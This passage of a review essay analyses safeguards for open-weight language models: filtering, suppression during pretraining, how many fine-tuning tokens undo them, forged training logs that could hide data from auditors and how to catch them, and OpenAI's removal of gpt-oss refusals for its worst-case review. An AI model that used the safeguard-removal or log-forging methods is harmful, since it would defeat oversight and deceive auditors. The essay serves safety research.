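O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by adding documents containing false biology to the annealing stage of training, hoping to make the correct version harder to learn. This did not improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting clues in the tests.

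Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler idea. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, up to 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical of them for another purpose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. In its simplest form, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

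where *L*<sub>medical</sub> measures the model's errors on medical text, η is the current learning rate and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to reduce errors, and this step adds it to increase them. GradDiff does much the same to a finished model, at a heavy cost in fluency. Here, ordinary pretraining continues between the steps and can repair the damage to other subjects.

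The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The column headings give the number of weights.

| Safeguard | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
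| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Undoing DETER took three times as much effort as undoing document filtering alone in the smallest model, and twenty times as much in the largest. DETER did little damage to general ability, but it hurt biology, the most closely related subject, noticeably more. A tester who looked only at performance before the attack would have ranked the safeguards differently. In the largest model, RMU damaged medical answers somewhat more than DETER did, yet undoing DETER took about 14 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

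One detail of the training code had a similar effect. An optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps a running record of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When they used a shared record in a model of 224 million weights, its errors on medical text rose three times as much as with separate records. But an attack undid nearly all the extra damage within its first few steps, and the model took less fine-tuning to restore than the one with separate records. A reviewer judging by outputs would therefore have preferred the weaker safeguard. A reviewer with the weights could have found the weakness by attacking the model, and one who had read both the code and this paper would have expected it.

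In absolute terms, all these safeguards were weak. The attacker restored every model, and restoring even the largest DETER model took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what it had seen in pretraining. The largest model with document filtering alone took 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. Some of this recovery was probably a matter of style, as in the previous study, and the results on medical questions were somewhat different. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest sizes, the DETER models stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones but ended up no worse than the token-filtered ones. Each model came from a single pretraining run, so the results could partly reflect chance.

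### When to introduce safety data

Filtering clearly works better the earlier it starts, because it can't remove what a model has already learned. The best time to start suppression or to show a model examples of safe behaviour is less obvious. With the number of suppression steps held fixed, Glarou and Jaggi found the most resistance when suppression started 60% of the way through pretraining. At 521 million weights, this made suppression 16 times as hard to undo as filtering, compared with 13.5 times when it started at the beginning. The late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They suggest that early in training the model has not yet separated medical knowledge from related knowledge, so suppression affects both.

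In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how willing models were to help with harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they introduced a mixture that included refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. They introduced the mixture at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling of replies, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This fits the view in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering harmful text doesn't teach a model to refuse.

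The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals by accident. Introducing safety data after 20% of training gave the most durable safety under ordinary sampling. But introducing it from the beginning worked best with a decoding method that steers away from text the model marks as harmful. A reviewer would therefore need to know both when the safety data was introduced and how the developer runs the model. An earlier start also means more safety data in total, which confounds the comparison. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

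*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from ordinary forgetting. The researchers mixed some music data into the pretraining of models with 135 million weights, which they later trained to specialise in music. Once the specialised training was complete, this early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music data. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music. With the total amount of music data fixed, giving more of it early made the models worse at music at first but better at retaining it.

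Feng and colleagues did not test safeguards, so we can only guess that refusals taught early will survive an attack. Their result does show that models can perform similarly right after training but differ in how durable their learning is, even when nobody has tried to remove anything. It also gives a reviewer reason to ask whether a developer taught refusals only at the end of training.

### Size and architecture

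The gap between safeguards tends to widen as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that RMU fell further behind filtering in larger models, and DETER's lead over both increased. Filtering itself doesn't necessarily get stronger, though. In the *DETER* experiments, undoing document filtering took slightly fewer tokens in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest had trained on about nine times as much text.

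The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford found that in a model with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens was nearly nine times as hard to undo as removing documents. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about two at one billion weights, with different filter settings and a different optimiser. For their largest model, they also weakened the suppression in DETER and made token filtering remove more text to keep general performance comparable across sizes, so their results for that model don't isolate the effect of size.

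It's hard to know what would happen in much larger models. *Deep Ignorance* used the largest models of these studies, at 6.9 billion weights, and tested only that size. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt.

There is little evidence on how architecture affects a safeguard's robustness. None of these five studies compares different designs while holding the training data fixed. All of them use fairly standard transformers, and none reports a test of a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token. Earlier results don't isolate the effect of architecture either. For instance, the defence VAA held on Zephyr and failed on Llama-3.1, but those models differ in their training data as well as their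 design. A reviewer therefore has reason to be wary of a claim that a safeguard will work on a new architecture because it worked on an old one.

### Measuring resistance directly

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that a reviewer needs to know what data the model was trained on. Every study here measured durability by fine-tuning finished models, and anyone with the weights could do the same. If a model resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the result is the same whether the cause was a filter, suppression or luck. The test would also reveal a filter that had failed without anyone knowing. The objection is right for claims about a specific attack on a specific model, where the test is better evidence than any description of a filter.

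The test is less useful for claims that go further. It can be expensive, mainly because a good attack needs specialist data and several repetitions, and fine-tuning costs more for larger models. It also has to stop after some number of fine-tuning steps, and as O'Brien and colleagues observe, an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. A reviewer who stops at 10,000 therefore needs some reason to expect that another 10,000 won't succeed either. Knowing that the model wasn't trained on the relevant text is a partial reason, though a reviewer can't tell from the training data how quickly a given model will learn.

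A developer may also test its attacks on a small version of a model and apply the result to a larger one. In the *DETER* experiments, this would have badly underestimated the protection at a billion weights. If Rathi and Radford are right about very capable models, it could overestimate the protection that filtering gives future models. The reviewer would at least need to know whether the developer used the same filter, threshold and order of stages at both sizes.

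The reviewer may also have no unfiltered model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained one, but their pretraining runs were covered by a computing contract worth $476,000, and a company is unlikely to train a second copy of its largest model for a reviewer. The reviewer would probably have to rely on smaller pairs of models and an account of how they differ from the full-size model.

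## A proof that weights cannot show what a model was trained on

A reviewer who relies on a developer's account of its filter, its forget set or the order of its training stages needs some way to check that account. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in general, neither the finished weights nor a step-by-step log of training can establish that a developer left out a particular piece of data. The paper is about privacy, where European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company that has already trained a model on the data may claim that the model has unlearned it.

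### How to forge a training log

At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of *b* examples, calculates the gradient of the loss ℓ for each one, and moves the weights by the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(w_t; x_i),$$

where η is the learning rate. The examples affect the weights only through this average, so two different batches with the same average gradient have exactly the same effect.

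Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0, and its loss on an example *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)². The gradient is then *w* − *x*. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch containing 2 and 6 has gradients of −2 and −6, which average −4, so the step moves *w* to 0.4. A batch containing 3 and 5 has gradients of −3 and −5, which also average −4, so it moves *w* to 0.4 too. If the person who supplied the 6 asks the company that trained the model to remove it, the company could leave the model alone and write "3 and 5" in the training log. An auditor who repeated the logged step would get 0.4 and find nothing wrong. Training with the 6 and training without it both lead to 0.4, so no one can tell from the weight which happened.

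Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a network with millions of weights, a forger is unlikely to match the recorded weights exactly, but an auditor usually can't require an exact match, because rounding errors vary between chips and even between runs. The auditor therefore accepts any step whose recomputed weights are within a small distance ε of the recorded ones. The forger's errors don't build up, because the forger keeps the real checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and changes only the batches, and the auditor starts each check from a recorded checkpoint.

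The proof depends on large batches. Treat the update from one random example as a random quantity with mean μ and total variance σ². The average update over a batch, *g*, has variance σ²/*b*, and by Chebyshev's inequality

$$P\big(\|g - \mu\| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If σ² is 1, ε is 0.1 and the batch has 10,000 examples, the update is 0.1 or more from the mean at most 1% of the time. The updates from two independent batches will therefore both be within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98% of the time. Larger batches bring the updates closer together. Thudi and colleagues conclude that for every tolerance above zero, there are finite datasets whose training logs someone could forge using a second dataset that shares no examples with the first, provided the forger can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data.

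They also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To remove one image from the log, they sampled random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶.

The result means that "this model has unlearned that example" is a claim about a procedure, which the weights alone can't confirm. A company has to show that its procedure would remove the example's influence and that it ran the procedure. The result doesn't mean that unlearning is impossible or that a developer can deny any training history it likes. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) take a similar approach to testing in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, scoring an unlearning method over many random divisions of the data instead of judging a single model. Retraining from scratch earns a perfect score by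 construction.

### How far the proof applies to misuse

A safeguard reviewer mainly wants to know what someone could make the model do. Since identical weights respond identically to fine-tuning, a forged log can't make a fragile safeguard durable or mislead a reviewer who attacks the weights directly. But it could mislead a reviewer about attacks nobody has tried. If a developer trained on virology papers and submitted a log that omitted them, the reviewer would wrongly expect that an attacker would have to teach the model virology from scratch.

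The theorem is limited because it assumes both datasets come from the same source. If the first contains virology papers, a large enough second one will contain different virology papers. So a developer might be able to deny having used a particular paper, but the theorem doesn't show that it could deny having used any virology at all. To do that, the developer would have to find harmless text whose gradients matched those of a whole dangerous subject, and removing one digit from a collection of 60,000 is no evidence that anyone can.

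*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* uses the forging theorem to argue that researchers should certify a model's outputs instead of its training history. Under its definition, a model must give acceptable answers on at least a share 1 − α of ordinary inputs and fail to give them on at least a share β of inputs about the forgotten material. Anyone with suitable test questions could check this without relying on a training log that might be forged. This standard is sensible for a model that people use as released. But the guarantee usually assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, and the paper acknowledges that deliberate probing can break this assumption. It suggests statistical corrections for unusual inputs, but these would not help against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because the certificate describes the model before the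 attack.

### Catching a forged log

Later research suggests that forging is easier to detect than the first experiment implied. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ. When existing forging methods had to replace every example in a batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference in two common number formats, and about 100 times in a third, less precise one. When they had to replace only one example in a batch of 100, the error in that third format was sometimes no larger than an honest difference, though not consistently throughout training. The largest network in these tests had under six million weights.

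An auditor also has to choose a tolerance, which is difficult without the developer's hardware. On a single chip, Suliman and colleagues saw honest errors of about 10⁻⁸ for the digit-reading network. Between two types of chip, the honest error reached 10⁻⁶ in one set-up, as large as the forging error that Thudi and colleagues reported. An auditor who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would have rejected an honest developer there. With the original hardware and software and the right settings, the honest error fell to zero, which earlier work had proved existing forging methods can't achieve.

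Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common usable forgeries are. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the volume of possible data that could stand in for a given example shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}.$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in an example, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example barely affects the gradient. If *d* − *r* is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of ten billion. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because forgeries can exist and still be very rare. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use strange-looking data, which an auditor could find with statistical tests. They model examples as points in a continuous space, which suits images better than text.

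### Replaying part of a training run

The simplest check would be to repeat the whole training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable because it would take as much computing power as the original run, and developers probably wouldn't hand over their data, weights and settings. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had proposed checking only part of the run. The developer first commits to its data by recording hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if the data does. It later discloses the data for a few stretches of training between checkpoints, and the auditor repeats only those. Researchers developed a similar scheme, proof of learning, to help developers show that a model is their own work.

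Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted this idea to check what data a model was trained on. Their method has three main parts. First, the developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of the whole dataset, and this seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document would give a completely different order, so a developer could no longer swap "2 and 6" for "3 and 5" afterwards without changing every other batch.

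Second, the reviewer looks for signs that the model really trained on the listed data. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the measure is

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W),$$

the model's average error on text it never trained on minus its error on *d*. This is usually highest at the checkpoint just after the model trained on *d*, then fades. A checkpoint that the developer invented, or spliced in from another run, doesn't show the same pattern. Third, the reviewer replays any stretch that looks suspicious.

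When run on 1% of the data, the new checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus the computation for replays. Choi and colleagues tested them on a model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion weights. The checks detected spliced runs, invented checkpoints and data that the developer falsely claimed to have used.

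They were worse at finding data that the developer had used and not declared, which matters more for a safeguard. A reviewer can't test whether a model has memorised text that the reviewer doesn't know about. Replaying a stretch of training did reveal undeclared data when it made up 5% of that stretch, but the reviewer has to pick the right stretch, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected. In their main experiment, a stretch between checkpoints was about 490 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering in their largest model with 100,000 tokens of medical papers, which would be 0.02% of such a stretch. A developer could get the most effect from those papers by putting them together at the end of training.

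The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, one of the ways developers teach models to refuse, because the data isn't known in advance. Because the reviewer sees the data, weights and code, which amount to the training recipe, Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Proving a run without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could commit to a dataset and prove that training on it produced the released weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which does this and then lets auditors request calculations on the hidden data. A reviewer might ask how many documents contain two or more terms from a biology filter and get a provably correct count without reading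 any of them.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' main experiment would take more than six months, even if a language model's steps took no longer to prove. Another obstacle is that these proofs can hide the data but not the training process, because the proof or the program that checks it encodes the process (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). They would therefore give little protection to a company whose main secret is its training method.

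Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving a model's test scores instead. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what those weights scored. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof prevents a developer from swapping in a safer model during the test, which is a danger when a reviewer has only query access. It doesn't verify how the developer trained the model, despite the "proof of training" in the system's name, and it doesn't let the reviewer fine-tune anything.

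### Hardware that signs for what it ran

Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can issue an attestation, a signed measurement of the software it loaded, whose signature an outsider can trace to the chip's manufacturer. If that software recorded hashes of the training data and the final weights, a reviewer would have evidence linking the software, the data and the weights. The reviewer would have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

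Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that secure training on four graphics processors took 8.68 times as long as ordinary training on average. One version of GPT-2 took 41.6 times as long, or about three times as long after they tuned the settings. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much smaller slowdowns on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Models with 41 and 43 billion weights took 11 to 13% longer to train in their recommended configurations. With a lower-precision format, the larger slowdown was 24%. Encrypting traffic between processors was the main cause of the slowdown in both studies, but their set-ups differ too much to show how far the hardware has improved.

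Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured speed but didn't test whether the protection holds. They also used only one machine, while developers train their largest models on many. In secure mode, processors in different machines can't exchange data directly and have to use a slower route, and its effect on training hasn't been measured. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a cheaper approach for older equipment. A small trusted processor holds the model, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics processors, and repeats a random sample of them to catch cheating.

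An attestation identifies a dataset by its hash, which shows that the developer used a particular file but not what the file contains. To support a claim about filtering, the developer could also run the filter in the secure environment, so that the record links the original text, the filter and the data that reached the model. The reviewer would still need the filter's error rates.

### A true record of a weak method

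None of these tools can establish that a safeguard will last. A perfect certificate of training would have confirmed that the RepNoise and TAR teams ran the methods they described, which nobody disputed, but both safeguards would still have failed when Qi and colleagues retested them.

The privacy problem that Thudi and colleagues studied is easier in this respect. Retraining a model without someone's data removes that data's influence by definition, so a company only has to prove that it did the retraining. No known training procedure gives a similar guarantee that a capable attacker will fail to misuse a model.

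Verifying how a model was trained therefore matters more for some safeguards than for others. It is especially important for data filtering, which depends on the dangerous text being absent from the training data. With tamper-resistant training, a reviewer learns more from attacking the weights than from proof that the developer followed its method. In either case, the record has to cover all training up to the released weights, since a short unrecorded fine-tuning run at the end could put back what the filter kept out.

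## The review of gpt-oss before its weights were released

A developer does not have to show that a safeguard will last if it assumes the safeguard will fail. OpenAI made this assumption before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Its researchers removed the model's refusals, made it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity through further training, and then assessed whether the result was too dangerous to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It supports a claim about the most that anyone could make the model do, which can be true even if every safeguard fails.

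As safeguards, OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology with a filter first built for GPT-4o, cut several biology datasets by about half, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

### Training the model to do harm

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data, a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can train gpt-oss much further. To imitate the most capable attackers, the researchers used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

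OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% and left its general ability intact, so the refusal training would not withstand an attacker who could train the model in the same way. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it worked, using public and internal question sets and laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

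### How capable it became

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the biology model with human experts on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above |
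| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus answer) | Above the first, below the second |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The released model scored 0% on the first test because it refused to answer. A reviewer who could only query it would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker could get from it.

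OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the hands-on questions and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web search. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio's wider assessment still placed the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

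The researchers also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the existing models, so any that matched gpt-oss were probably at least as capable. But where gpt-oss led, as on TroubleshootingBench, some of the lead may have come from the extra training and the web search.

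Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges and completed none of five simulated network attacks unaided. It had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon.

An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues modelled the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts as

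$$100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where *p* is the success rate of one attempt. The exponent α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. With α = 1, this is the formula for independent attempts that applied to repeated attacks on TAR. If *p* were 5%, solving 75% of the challenges would take about 27 attempts with α = 1 but about 730 with α = 0.5. Fitting the formula to their own results, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws in private, but an intruder on a live system would risk being noticed.

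### What METR saw and what it could recommend

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR later published an account of its part, which was what the industry calls a methodology review. OpenAI initially gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had undergone the same kind of fine-tuning. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. METR's list of what it received does not include access to gpt-oss.

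OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to propose additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the threat model assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further.

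METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's own table lists eight as implemented, and METR considers a ninth partly addressed. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. These totals don't quite match METR's, since they would leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations but six urgent ones. OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled some recommendations differently.

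The most useful recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend heavily on that one test. METR asked for further checks on it and for fine-tuning data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested every model. It also added the protocols with planted errors to the training data and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not online. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts on both tests, which is better evidence of its limits than a low score from a model not trained on the skill. METR could see that the attack had not trained the model closely enough for ProtocolQA because it knew what the fine-tuning data contained.

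OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations, without saying who made them. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. Another was to measure what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model for most questions and an open one for those the closed model refuses. OpenAI said closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the result would reveal little about real misuse. That is a fair point about the tests, but it means OpenAI did not measure the combined attack.

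### A ceiling without a published threshold

METR considers one urgent recommendation only partly addressed. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, taking into account test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised this again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them.

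The missing criteria matter because a claim about maximum capability depends on both the model's best score and the score that would count as dangerous. METR could examine how OpenAI had estimated the model's best score but not how it had set the dangerous one. On the hands-on questions, the fine-tuned model scored above one expert baseline and below another, so the result could count for or against the release depending on which baseline OpenAI used. The comparison with o3 doesn't settle this, because OpenAI had classified o3 by its own criteria too. There may also have been little room for error, since METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI began treating a newer system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025.

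The dispute supports Hadley's complaint that developers measure safety privately and against standards they set themselves. OpenAI might reasonably reply that no set of test scores captures everything that matters, and that a fixed pass mark could force a bad decision. METR suggests a compromise that would partly meet this objection, in which a developer could update its thresholds regularly as long as it gave them to the public or outside reviewers before testing began.

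METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its original text mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper when discussing how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. The edit therefore removed information about the one urgent recommendation that METR did not consider fully implemented. Readers know that the draft and the paper differed on something relevant to the criteria, but they can't judge how important the difference was.

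### How much of the recipe a ceiling needs

METR and the other reviewers improved the study without the code or data that OpenAI had used to pretrain gpt-oss. They mostly needed information about the attack. This suggests that a reviewer may need to know less about how a model was trained to judge a claim about its maximum capability than to judge a claim about the durability of its safeguards. However, one untried attack could prove either claim wrong. According to the model card, its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds on what the model can do.

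The claim about capability has the advantage of not depending on the refusal training. Once that training is gone, a reviewer doesn't need to know how OpenAI did it or how long it would have lasted. OpenAI can also attack with better tools than most attackers have. UK AISI favours giving auditors full access to open-weight models because it allows more rigorous estimates of worst-case harm. With the weights of gpt-oss, METR could have run its own attack and relied less on OpenAI's. But an outsider with two weeks and no comparable training system might well have produced a weaker attack than OpenAI's.

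The reviewer still needs some training information, starting with whether the developer used a method such as TAR or SpecDef to make fine-tuning fail. If the developer attacked a model protected in this way, a low score might reflect the protection rather than the limits of the model's ability. A true statement that the model has no such protection would rule out this explanation and reveal almost nothing about how the model was trained.

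The data filter is harder to discount because it can lower the model's maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents that the filter removed, might make the model more dangerous than their reinforcement learning did. For indirect evidence, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology datasets OpenAI had not halved in the same way. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, they performed similarly on biology, so the researchers suggest that an attacker might not gain much in a short time by adding biology text.

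This comparison is weak evidence because it concerns a halving of some datasets, and half of a large collection may contain most of the facts in the whole. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites the result as a case where filtering was ineffective, in contrast to *Deep Ignorance*, and suggests that the details of a filter may matter. A reviewer trying to estimate the ceiling of gpt-oss would need to know how much OpenAI's filter removed and how hard it would be for an attacker to collect the missing documents.

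The details of an attack can be commercially sensitive too. OpenAI used what Wallace and colleagues call its most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques, along with browsing data from its Deep Research product. From a full account, competitors could learn a good deal about how OpenAI trains its commercial models, and attackers could learn how to proceed. The published paper gives only a general description to avoid helping attackers. The reviewers saw more, including the composition of the data, but METR doesn't mention them seeing the training code or the system that ran it.

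A mistake in the attack code, like the one in the RepNoise team's program, would make a model look safer to release, and a developer eager to publish would have little reason to look for it. In response to a recommendation, OpenAI had its own researchers check that the attack's settings were the best available. The large gains in biology show that the attack worked to some extent, but an outside reviewer can't tell from them how much more a better-run attack would have achieved. For cybersecurity, where the training barely helped, the reviewer has even less evidence of how well the attack was run.

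### Budget and later advances

The estimate also depends on the attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues assume seven figures, which could mean $1 million or $9 million. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The attacker could therefore buy anywhere from about a quarter of the computing power used in the original training to more than twice as much. The top of this range is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker lacks the computing power to train such a model from scratch. A reviewer would want an exact budget and a record of what the simulated attack cost.

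The ceiling on a model's harmful capabilities also rises after release, because training methods improve and attackers gain access to better data. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open models became more capable of harm after training on seemingly harmless answers from a more advanced model. The experiments did not include gpt-oss, but they suggest that an estimate made with 2025 data will become too low. A developer can't withdraw the weights when that happens, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month.

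An outsider would find it difficult to confirm or refute OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned models or published the hands-on questions. Someone who fine-tuned gpt-oss to a higher level of biological skill could show this on public tests, but would need help from OpenAI or its partners to place the result on OpenAI's own scale. Removing the model's refusals is far easier for outsiders, but it would not contradict the estimate, because OpenAI assumed that outsiders would do this.

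Newer models can't show whether the estimate was right either, but they have overtaken the models that OpenAI used for comparison. When Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo in December, it compared Ergo with a newer generation of open models. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 77.9% on the coding test DeepSWE, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%, but on a test of scientific computing tasks it scored 35.7% to Astra's 67.9%. In 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity. By September 2026, it had placed Astra at Critical, the level above High, in *Path to Astra*.

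Gpt-oss therefore adds less to what is freely available now than it did in 2025. That does not make it safer, and judging releases only by what they add could justify a long series of them, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. In the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2026, they conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". This goes a step beyond what they measured, which was test scores, mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

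Few developers had adopted the method by early 2026. In March, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. Thinking Machines has also used the method on its Inkling models. Hadley proposes a different test before open release, which would measure how well a model resists the removal of its safeguards. Gpt-oss passed OpenAI's test of capability but would probably have failed Hadley's, given how completely OpenAI removed the model's refusals.

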